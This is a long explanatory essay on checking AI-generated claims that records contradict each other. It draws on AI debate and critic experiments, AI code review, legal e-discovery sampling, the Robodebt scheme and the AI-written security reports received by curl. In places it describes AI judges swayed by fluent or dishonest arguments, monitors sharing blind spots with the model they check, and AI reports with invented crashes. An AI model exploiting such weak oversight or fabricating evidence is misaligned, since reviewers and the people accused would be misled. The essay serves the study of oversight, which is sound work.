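Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AI models helped judges answer questions correctly. They also hid the story from the judge. In each round, the system generated up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly in each study.

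| | Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | AI debaters, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% (guessing) | 50% (guessing) | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 84% | 78% | 88% | 76% |

Making the AI debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. In consultancies, where a single AI argues for one answer, a more persuasive consultant made judges less accurate. Training a single AI to explain its claims of contradiction more convincingly could therefore make reviewers worse at rejecting the false ones.

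### Quotations with and without argument

Khan and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from the quotations. They ran debates and consultancies with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater on the wrong side could make up events that the judge could not check. It was most accurate with quotations alone, because adding arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

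The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find bare quotations hard to follow. They did not repeat this comparison with human judges, who might benefit more from an explanation. Still, the result supports keeping the prose in a claim of contradiction short. In a valve debate with quotations only, one side would show the 09:10 and 11:30 entries and the other would show the 10:45 entry, which would be enough for most judges.

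Quotations protect the judge in a debate because both sides can supply them, but the honest side has to choose them well. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the honest side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem with human debaters, where the honest side had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

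### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

In these successful experiments, the judge couldn't read the story, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge passages from it. But a reviewer comparing two records can usually open both. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that earlier experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which judges had all the information, found little or no benefit.

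Elasky and colleagues tested this situation with newer models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, given the problem, the solution and the arguments, judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

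The table shows how much the judge's score changed when the critic took part. The score averages how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, in a sample of cases the researchers reviewed.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
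|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic wrote, for example by working through an input the critic had given as a counterexample. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate the effects of these two conditions or rule out that more capable models are simply better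 at debate. The benefit also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points.

A single criticism provided almost all of the benefit. Further rounds of reply changed few verdicts and did not improve accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had reported a similar pattern. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time after a debate, 82.2% after reading separate cases for each answer, and 73.5% after hearing only one side. On harder questions, the corresponding figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. So most of the gain came from hearing both sides, and much less from letting them respond to each other.

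The results fit fairly well with the idea that a critic helps when it gives the judge something the judge lacks and can check. Parrish and colleagues' judges got arguments that may have told them little more than a quick look at the text would have. Khan and colleagues' judges got verified passages from a story they couldn't read, and in Elasky and colleagues' study, critics pointed out errors that the better judges had overlooked. Kenton and colleagues' weaker results are compatible with this idea, though their experiments differed in too many ways to confirm it.

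A reviewer with two long records falls between these cases. The reviewer has the whole log but hasn't read it and would like to avoid doing so. A critic that finds the 10:45 line therefore supplies evidence the reviewer would not otherwise see. One claim and one reply are probably enough for this, and they keep the reading short.

### Blind spots that two models share

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If both search the log only for "Valve 12", both miss the "V12" entry, and the reviewer sees a claim that appears to have survived an opponent's search. In the example of 100 claims, the opponent refuted 80% of the false ones. If it shares the first model's blind spots and refutes only 30%, 56 false claims remain alongside the 20 real ones, so only 26% of the unrefuted claims are real. The reviewer would see the same kind of report in both cases, "no resolving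 passage found".

The CMU comparison suggests that this is a real concern, since AI reviewers repeated each other's points far more often than human reviewers did. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* also reports that AI peer review lacks diversity. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics more often erred by approving wrong solutions than by inventing objections to right ones. For a claim that two records contradict each other, the equivalent mistake would be to accept the claim too soon.

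A critic model from another company may help, but it could still miss the same passages as the first model. Having the two models search differently is safer. The critic could start from a list of every name for the valve, or read all the entries between the two times instead of searching for particular words. The team running the system can then measure s directly by planting passages that resolve apparent contradictions in test records and counting how many the critic finds.

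### Judges who reward fluency

Debate also depends on a judge who responds to evidence rather than style, and AI judges have known weaknesses here. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so they imposed strict word limits. The model's verdict sometimes changed when they swapped the order of the two answers, sometimes with over 98% confidence both times. It also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite its instructions. Newer models may be less prone to these errors, but anyone using an AI judge can easily check whether swapping the answers changes its verdict.

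Human judges did not show the same bias towards one position, but they made other mistakes. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they got wrong, and 25% of those debates ended after a single round, before anyone could challenge a lie. A few judges were swayed by rhetoric. Judges were also overconfident when they felt most certain, and were right in 88% of the human debates where they reported at least 95% confidence.

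Some false arguments are hard to refute even for a debater who knows they are wrong. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics problems in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. The opponent knew the conclusion was false but couldn't identify the faulty step, and the judge couldn't distinguish the argument from a sound one of the same length. Michael and colleagues rarely saw this in their own debates, where a short quotation could often settle the question. The problem is more likely when a claimed contradiction depends on a dozen linked records.

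A partial remedy is to have the first model number the assumptions that link the two records, and have the critic attack one of them. For the valve claim, the critic has to refute only the assumption that the valve did not move. The judge can then ignore how well either model writes and check the log for a single entry showing that the valve moved.

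## Choosing which claims to check: thresholds, sampling and legal document review

A critic can remove many false claims, but somebody still has to decide which of the remaining ones are worth a person's time. OpenAI faced the same decision with an AI code reviewer, which reads proposed changes to a program and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wanted it to make the comments with the highest value of

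P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and C_saved is the cost a correct comment prevents. C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment. C_false alarm is the harm a wrong comment does beyond the time spent checking it.

### The break-even probability

A claim is worth showing if its value is above zero. With p for the probability that the claim is correct, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of verification and F for the cost of a false alarm, the condition is

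pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

which rearranges to

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose catching a real conflict between two valve records saves the plant $100 on average, mostly in wasted work by crews who would have relied on the wrong record. A check takes 20 minutes and costs $20. A false alarm costs another $10, because the operator who made the entry has to answer questions about it. The break-even probability is 30/110, or about 27%. Checking a claim with a 40% chance of being right gains the plant $14 on average, while checking one with a 20% chance loses it $8.

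If the interface displays the log entries between the two times, a check might take 10 minutes instead of 20. The threshold then falls to 20/110, or about 18%. It falls by less than half because the loss from a false alarm stays the same. The table shows the effect on an invented batch of 170 claims, assuming the AI's probabilities are accurate.

| Probability that a claim is real | Claims | Real conflicts | Worth checking at $20 each | Worth checking at $10 each |
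|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | No | No |

With the cheaper check, reviewers see 24 of the 29 real conflicts instead of 16, and their total time rises only from 10 hours to 11 hours 40 minutes. The net value rises from $860 to $1,240. Of that gain, $300 comes from spending less on the 30 claims they would have checked anyway. The 40 extra claims add only $80 because they are barely above the threshold.

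The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong valve record could cause $10,000 of damage, a claim with a 0.3% chance of being right would be worth spending 20 minutes to check. The rule also assumes that the checker reaches the right verdict. If checkers recognise only 70% of the real conflicts they are shown, each real claim saves $70 on average, and the threshold at $20 per check rises from 27% to about 38%.

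The harm from a false alarm isn't constant either, since a person who sees many of them may stop reading the reports. Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall because they expected developers to bypass a reviewer that raised many false alarms, however many bugs it could find.

### What developers did with the comments

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside the company, as well as every internal one. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer also commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written alone. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code.

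These percentages don't measure precision, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or put off fixing a real bug. More than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive, but that figure leaves out everyone who didn't react.

Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explained why better figures are hard to get. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to grade the comments, but they struggled to judge code they did not maintain. Several times, Trębacz had also dismissed a comment as wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. If checking costs a dollar a minute, an hour-long check would raise the threshold in the valve example to 64%.

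As a code reviewer, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could search and run the whole codebase than when it saw only the changed lines. Developers can also set the threshold for reporting problems, by asking for only the most certain and critical ones or for as many as possible.

When the threshold is high, a clean review means only that no finding seemed likely and serious enough to show. Trębacz and colleagues worried that teams would treat it as a guarantee, and Trębacz reported early signs of this. Likewise, when an AI reports no contradictions in a set of records, it means only that none seemed likely and serious enough to report.

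### How lawyers review more documents than they can read

Lawyers have long experience in choosing what to check. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of emails to find them. This process is called e-discovery, and a document is "responsive" if it falls within the other side's demand.

In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a research organisation, studied what eight very large companies spent on producing documents in 57 legal cases. Reviewing the documents typically took about 73% of that money, far more than collecting or processing them. The most optimistic claims for a human reviewer's speed were about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. At that speed, reviewing a million documents would take 10,000 hours.

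The reviewers were also inconsistent. In one experiment that Pace and Zakaras describe, seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions judged 12,000 groups of related documents. One team marked 23% of the groups responsive and another marked 54%.

Technology-assisted review reduces the reading. In a common version, it works like this:

1. Lawyers label some documents as responsive or not.
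2. A program learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents.
3. Lawyers read from the top of the ranking, and the program updates it as they go.
4. They stop when few of the documents they reach are responsive.
5. They check random samples to estimate how accurate and complete the review was.

The last step matters because people are bad at judging how much they have missed. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes an earlier experiment by Blair and Maron in which skilled paralegals searched until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, when they had actually found 20%.

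Grossman and Cormack compared technology-assisted review with human review on emails from Enron. For five mock legal requests, two teams using software read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Their precision averaged 84.7%, compared with 31.7% for people who judged every document in a sample. Their recall averaged 76.7%, compared with 59.3%, though that difference could be due to chance. Cormack had taken part in one of the two teams. Both were chosen from the competition's eleven teams as the most likely to beat human review, so the results show what good software could do rather than how a typical product performed.

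Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of these to be plain mistakes and only 4% to be open to reasonable dispute. In one of the mistakes, an employee wrote "I'll be shredding 'till 11am", and the reviewer marked the document as unrelated to the destruction of documents. Reasonable dispute is probably more common with claims of contradiction, since the financial experts who graded GPT-5's claims often disagreed about what counted as an inconsistency.

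### Sampling the claims an AI makes

A random sample of the flagged items gives an estimate of precision. Suppose an AI reports 1,000 contradictions, and a reviewer checks 100 at random and finds 40 real. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.096

so the precision of the whole batch is probably between 30% and 50%. That range lies above the 27% threshold, so the plant should check the other 900 claims. If the reviewer had checked only 25 claims and found 10 real, the range would be 21% to 59%, and the plant wouldn't know whether to continue.

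The plant can also use a sample to test the AI's probabilities. If only 15% of the claims the AI rates at 40% turn out to be correct, the plant should compare 15%, rather than 40%, with its threshold.

Knowing what the AI decided can bias a reviewer's verdicts. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), recommend that lawyers first judge a sample without seeing the software's classification, then look again at the disagreements and log every verdict they change. To check contradictions, a reviewer could judge a mix of flagged and unflagged pairs of records without being told which the AI had flagged.

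### Sampling what the AI discarded

Lawyers estimate what a review missed by sampling the documents it discarded. This check is called an elusion test, and elusion is the share of discarded documents that turn out to be responsive. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, an earlier sample suggested that 2% of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, were responsive. The review flags 8,500 documents and discards 491,500. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 responsive ones.

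| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion | 0.67% | 0.35% to 1.2% |
| Responsive documents missed | about 3,290 | 1,720 to 5,900 |
| Recall | 67% | 41% to 83% |

The review probably missed a third of the responsive documents, even though its elusion rate was only 0.67%. The discarded set is so large that even 0.67% of it is a lot of documents. The estimate of recall is very uncertain because it is based on only ten documents.

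A limit on elusion can therefore be almost meaningless when responsive documents are rare. In *James v. Cerebras*, a 2026 California case, the two sides agreed on rules for AI review that a judge then adopted. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the two sides expect elusion of no more than 3%, measured on a sample with a margin of error of two percentage points. In the example above, a program that discarded all 500,000 documents would pass with an elusion rate of 2%.

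### A check that missed a third of the documents

An elusion test can also sample the wrong documents. In 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In one, a 24-person team used older ranking software. In the other, a lawyer wrote instructions for a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, which classified every document. The researchers scored both reviews against an expert's labels on a random sample of 1,000 documents.

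Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a review in which the human team's elusion test indicated that it had found 100% of the responsive documents, but the expert's sample put its recall at 64%. The elusion test covered only the documents that the software had set aside, so it missed responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Those wrong labels also went back to the software as training data. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers rejected as well as those they never read.

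Anyone checking claims of contradiction needs the same precaution, because a sample of unflagged pairs won't include a real conflict that the AI flagged and a tired reviewer dismissed.

The generative AI tool had 88% recall, and the work took one lawyer 18 hours, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. Its precision was 28.6%, lower than the team's 39.2%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the recall comparison was unfair because human reviewers made the final decision in one review but not in the other. They recalculated recall with the same rule for both.

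| | Generative AI | Older ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| The software decides | 88% | 97.2% |
| The reviewers can reject what it selects | 59.5% | 64% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software had put forward about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman also developed a rival method, which did about as well as the AI tool after training on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels. The table also shows that a human check at the end of a system can lower recall. The reviewers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so adding their review reduced the AI's recall from 88% to 59.5%.

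The expert wasn't a perfect standard either. Keeling's team showed him the AI's reasoning and cited passages for documents he had marked as not responsive. Out of 151 close calls, he changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody can tell from this whether the AI corrected him or merely persuaded him. No second expert reviewed the changes, and the team didn't test whether the AI could also persuade him to change correct answers.

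The experiments on explanations suggest that an AI's explanations could persuade reviewers. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the company that sells Relativity aiR, recommend using an AI's cited passages and explanations for quality control only as a supplement to random sampling.

Another approach is to send only the uncertain documents to a lawyer. In *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) simulated this for privileged documents, which a company can withhold, such as confidential advice from a lawyer. Lawyers saw fewer than a quarter of the documents, and the risk of giving up privilege by mistake fell by up to 61% compared with letting the AI decide alone. The documents were synthetic, so results in a real case could be quite different. The method also can't catch errors the AI is confident about.

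### What courts have asked for

American courts haven't settled how much evidence of accuracy a party using generative AI must provide. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), the plaintiffs wanted to audit LinkedIn's use of Relativity aiR. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, the court treated the tool as "a form of technology-assisted review", which courts have accepted for more than a decade. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026) reports that the judge refused the audit because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced.

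That puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because they can't easily identify documents they have never seen. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that it depended on the facts of the case. The same month, another court in the district ordered a party to hand over a sample of documents, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. The agreement in *Cerebras* went further and required the parties to disclose the instructions they gave the AI.

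### Why contradictions are harder to sample

A lawyer can judge whether a document is responsive by reading that document alone, but a reviewer has to read both valve records to judge whether they contradict each other. This makes some of the lawyers' methods much less useful here.

One problem is that a document review can lose a larger share of contradictions than of records, because each contradiction involves at least two records. Suppose the review keeps 80% of the relevant records, and whether it keeps one doesn't affect whether it keeps another. It then keeps both of two conflicting records only 64% of the time. If a third record reconciles two that seem to conflict, there is also a 13% chance that the review keeps those two and loses the third. Nobody could then refute the false claim of a contradiction from the remaining records.

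Contradictory pairs are also far rarer than responsive documents, which makes elusion tests impractical. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the Rule of Three, under which a random sample of n discarded items that contains no responsive ones implies that their share of all discarded items is probably below 3/n. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives a limit of 1%. For the three million pairs of clauses in the Defense Department manual, that would show only that the AI had probably missed fewer than 30,000 contradictions. To show that it had missed fewer than ten, reviewers would have to judge about 900,000 pairs and find no contradictions.

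Measuring recall directly is no easier. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm says it usually requires a sample of about 400 documents divided by the share that are relevant. About one pair in 15,000 of the local-government policies contained a planted contradiction, so the sample would need six million pairs, about four times as many as exist.

Reviewers could instead sample single statements and search the whole collection for anything that conflicts with each one. If 3.3% of statements have a conflict, as Semnani and colleagues estimated for Wikipedia, reviewers would need about 12,000 statements under Dimm's rule. Checking them at 6.5 minutes each would take 1,300 hours, even if somebody had already gathered the evidence. A smaller sample would give a rougher answer. Planting known contradictions takes much less work but is less realistic.

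### Comparing testimony

Lawyers can also use AI tools to look for contradictions between a witness's statements. The Redgrave results are weak evidence about such tools, because every result in that study was a yes-or-no label on one document. Cameron argues that lawyers already rely on AI for summaries, chronologies and narratives without comparable validation, and that a chronology has no simple answer key. A list of inconsistencies in testimony has no simple answer key either, because the tool has to choose the passages and interpret them.

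Suppose an operator testifies in March that Valve 12 was closed and in May that it was open. In March, the operator might have answered "Yes, it was" to a question about 09:10, while the May question was about 11:30. A tool that quotes only the answers would make them look contradictory, so it should also quote both questions, with page and line numbers. To test the tool, lawyers could independently mark the conflicts in a set of transcripts, settle their disagreements, and then measure the tool's precision and recall against the agreed list. Whether a court would treat the answers as inconsistent is a separate legal question.

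### What a sample says about one claim

Sampling can support decisions about a whole batch, such as whether to check the rest or buy the tool. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of 1,000 claims and finds that 95 are correct. The precision of the batch is probably between about 91% and 99%. But around 50 of the 1,000 claims are false, and the sample doesn't identify which of the 900 unchecked claims are false.

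The result may not apply to the next batch either. If the control-room clock runs an hour fast in April, it could lead the AI to make dozens of false claims that a sample from March would not have shown.

Lawyers can accept some errors in a large production because the rules require a reasonable search, not a perfect one. But an accusation against one person needs its own check. Even if the valve claim came from a batch in which 95% of the claims were correct, the 10:45 entry would still refute it. Somebody has to read the log before the plant disciplines the inspector for a false entry.

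## Who has to prove the contradiction

If the plant doesn't read the log before accusing the inspector of making a false entry, the inspector has to find the 10:45 line to answer the accusation. The reading takes about as long whoever does it. But an employer that can leave the checking to its staff loses little by sending out every claim, and having to check each one first would give it a reason to drop the weak ones.

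The formula for deciding which claims to check assumed that one organisation gains from the true claims and also pays for checks and false alarms. If somebody else pays, the claimant's sum is much simpler. Let p be the chance that the claim is right, R what a correct claim earns the claimant, and c the cost of making it. Sending the claim pays if

pR > c

The calculation of whether to send a claim no longer includes the work of verifying it or the harm from false alarms. AI reduces the effort of making a claim to almost nothing, so even one that is almost certainly wrong can be worth sending.

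### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government left the checking to the people it accused. Its Department of Human Services compared tax records with the earnings that welfare recipients had reported, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. This was automated record matching with simple arithmetic, not a language model. The judge who approved the final settlement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, described how it worked:

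1. The department took a person's income from the tax office and divided it evenly over the fortnights of the period.
2. It compared this assumed income with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the figures suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference.
4. If the person didn't explain it sufficiently, the department decided that they owed a debt.

A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the tax office has a single income figure of A$26,000 for all 26 fortnights of the year.

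| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Receiving benefits | No | Yes |
| Earnings reported per fortnight | No report needed | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting per fortnight | Not compared | A$1,000 |

Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With an assumed income of A$1,000 a fortnight, the worker seems entitled to only A$50 and overpaid by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt is A$5,850, although the worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

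Both records are accurate, and they conflict only if we assume the money arrived evenly through the year. The worker's fortnightly reports cover half the year, so A$0 in those reports is compatible with an annual total of A$26,000. An annual total would contradict fortnightly reports if, for example, the reports covered the whole year and added up to a different amount.

The assumption was a poor one for welfare recipients. The Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many of them have casual or intermittent work, so their averaged income is unlikely to match their actual income. Students are a clear case because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy. He had warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *income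 averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

Payslips would have resolved the invented worker's case, but the worker had to produce them. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Someone who had thrown away old payslips, or whose employer had closed, could be right but unable to prove it. Robodebt treated the claimed contradiction as confirmed in such cases, though a careful checker would have called it neither confirmed nor refuted.

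The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government kept the scheme going even though tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt and it had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. Beach noted many documented deaths connected with these debts.

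A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes had obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, which no welfare recipient disputing a letter could have done.

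The inquiry also changed the outcome in court. In 2021, the government had settled a class action for A$112 million, on top of cancelling the debts and refunding what it had collected. At the time, the Federal Court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers appealed, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for it. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements with their costs add up to about that much, so most of the total is probably money the government had no lawful basis to demand.

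Some of the discrepancies did lead to real debts. About 202,000 people in the class action had debts the department had calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, and the court thought their claims against the government were weak. Matching tax records with benefit records was a reasonable way to decide whose payslips to check, but the department went wrong when it used the match in place of the payslips.

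### Rules that make the accuser check first

In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 added rules to the Privacy Act for federal agencies that compare computerised records about benefits. Before an agency cuts or stops somebody's payments because of a match, it normally has to verify the information independently. It must then send the person its findings, explain how to contest them, and wait for a reply. The waiting period is 30 days unless the benefit programme has its own.

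The Act also defines verification. For income, the agency has to confirm the amount, whether the person really had the use of it, and when they had it. In the invented worker's case, checking the dates would have exposed the mistake, because all the income came before January.

These protections have gaps. The Act exempts several kinds of matching, including some that use tax data. An agency's data integrity board can also waive independent verification for certain benefit records if it is highly confident they are accurate. Officials can also verify records carelessly. Still, under the Act, an unanswered letter can't be the agency's only evidence.

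Courts have a similar rule for witnesses. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 613, as amended in December 2024, a lawyer normally can't introduce outside evidence of a witness's earlier inconsistent statement until the witness has had a chance to explain or deny it. The older wording allowed that chance to come later, when the witness might already have left. If a lawyer has a transcript that seems to contradict the valve operator's testimony, the operator can now explain, before the transcript is introduced, that the earlier question was about 09:10. The judge can make exceptions, and the rule doesn't cover statements by the opposing party.

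Under both Rule 613 and Robodebt, the accused is asked for an explanation, which is sensible because the person who made a statement often knows best what it meant. Under Robodebt, failing to explain was enough to create the debt. But a witness who can't explain an inconsistency in court doesn't automatically lose. The jury still weighs both statements, and the lawyer still has to produce the earlier one.

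Journalists who check public claims also do much of the work of verification. The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute, requires its members to identify their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, with links where possible, unless naming a source would endanger somebody. Members should also prefer primary sources and present the relevant evidence on both sides. The last requirement matters most for contradictions, because links to the two conflicting valve entries wouldn't lead a reader to the 10:45 entry.

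### AI-written security reports at curl

None of these rules was written for claims that a machine can produce by the thousand. The open-source project curl has dealt with such claims for several years. Its software transfers data over networks, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Anybody can report a suspected security hole in it. Like a claim of contradiction, such a report takes little effort to generate and can force somebody to read a great deal.

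In December 2023, curl received a neat report of a memory error in its WebSocket code, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, then questioned the reporter for much of the day before concluding that the error didn't exist. An obviously bad report would have taken much less time to reject.

Between 2019 and January 2026, the project also paid researchers just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. If a report costs a dollar to generate, sending reports is profitable on average as long as more than one in 1,150 is correct. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report took three or four maintainers between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Only about 5% of reports that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours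 for each real one.

Milder measures had failed. According to LWN, a technology news site, Stenberg asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. The project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026.

| Period | Volume of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Lower | Over 15% in most years |
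| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | Not given |
| One week in October 2026 | About ten a day | Not given |

The number of reports fell at first, then rose to record levels, and the reports were much better. Better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than the end of the bounty does. When Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, asked other open-source projects, more than two dozen confirmed the same trend, and not all of them had ended a bounty that winter. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

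More accurate reports didn't reduce curl's work. When curl received two reports a week and confirmed 5%, it had a real vulnerability about every ten weeks and roughly two other reports a week to dismiss. When it received seven a week and confirmed 15%, it had about one real vulnerability and six other reports a week. In the earlier value formula, p rose, but so did the effort of verification, because a detailed and mostly correct report takes longer to assess. The average harm prevented probably fell, because the new findings tended to be less serious.

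In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with programs to reproduce them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts: 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 weren't bugs, and 1 was completely wrong. That last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real bugs, but only 5 (11%) identified vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its requirements for what counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the difference.

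Similar imbalances occur elsewhere. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. A scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with 9 cents to produce each one. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the company has an interest in making such scans look wasteful, but even at three minutes each, checking would cost about 40 times as much as scanning.

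### Asking for a demonstration

One remedy is to refuse any claim that doesn't come with a demonstration the receiver can repeat. The receiver has to run the demonstration, because early AI reports sometimes included invented crashes and invented output from debugging tools. The curl project already filters proposed code changes this way. About 200 automated jobs test each one, and the maintainers needn't look at it until it passes.

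For a claim of contradiction, the equivalent is the claim template, which includes quotations a program can check and searches it can rerun before a person reads anything. This mostly takes computing time, and VeriSpec showed that stricter requirements can leave people with far fewer claims to review.

But a demonstration may prove less than the claim. Anthropic's programs could show that curl misbehaved, but not that it endangered anybody. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains that AI models combine options in ways nobody is likely to use. Two rules can likewise conflict in a situation that will never arise. A demonstration also can't rule out the existence of another passage that resolves the conflict.

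A strict requirement can also shut out people who are right. A worker who sees a false entry on an inspection sheet may have no access to the control-room log, and so can't quote or search it. The plant could accept the worker's report as a question to look into, as long as it checks the records itself before accusing anybody.

### Deposits and limits

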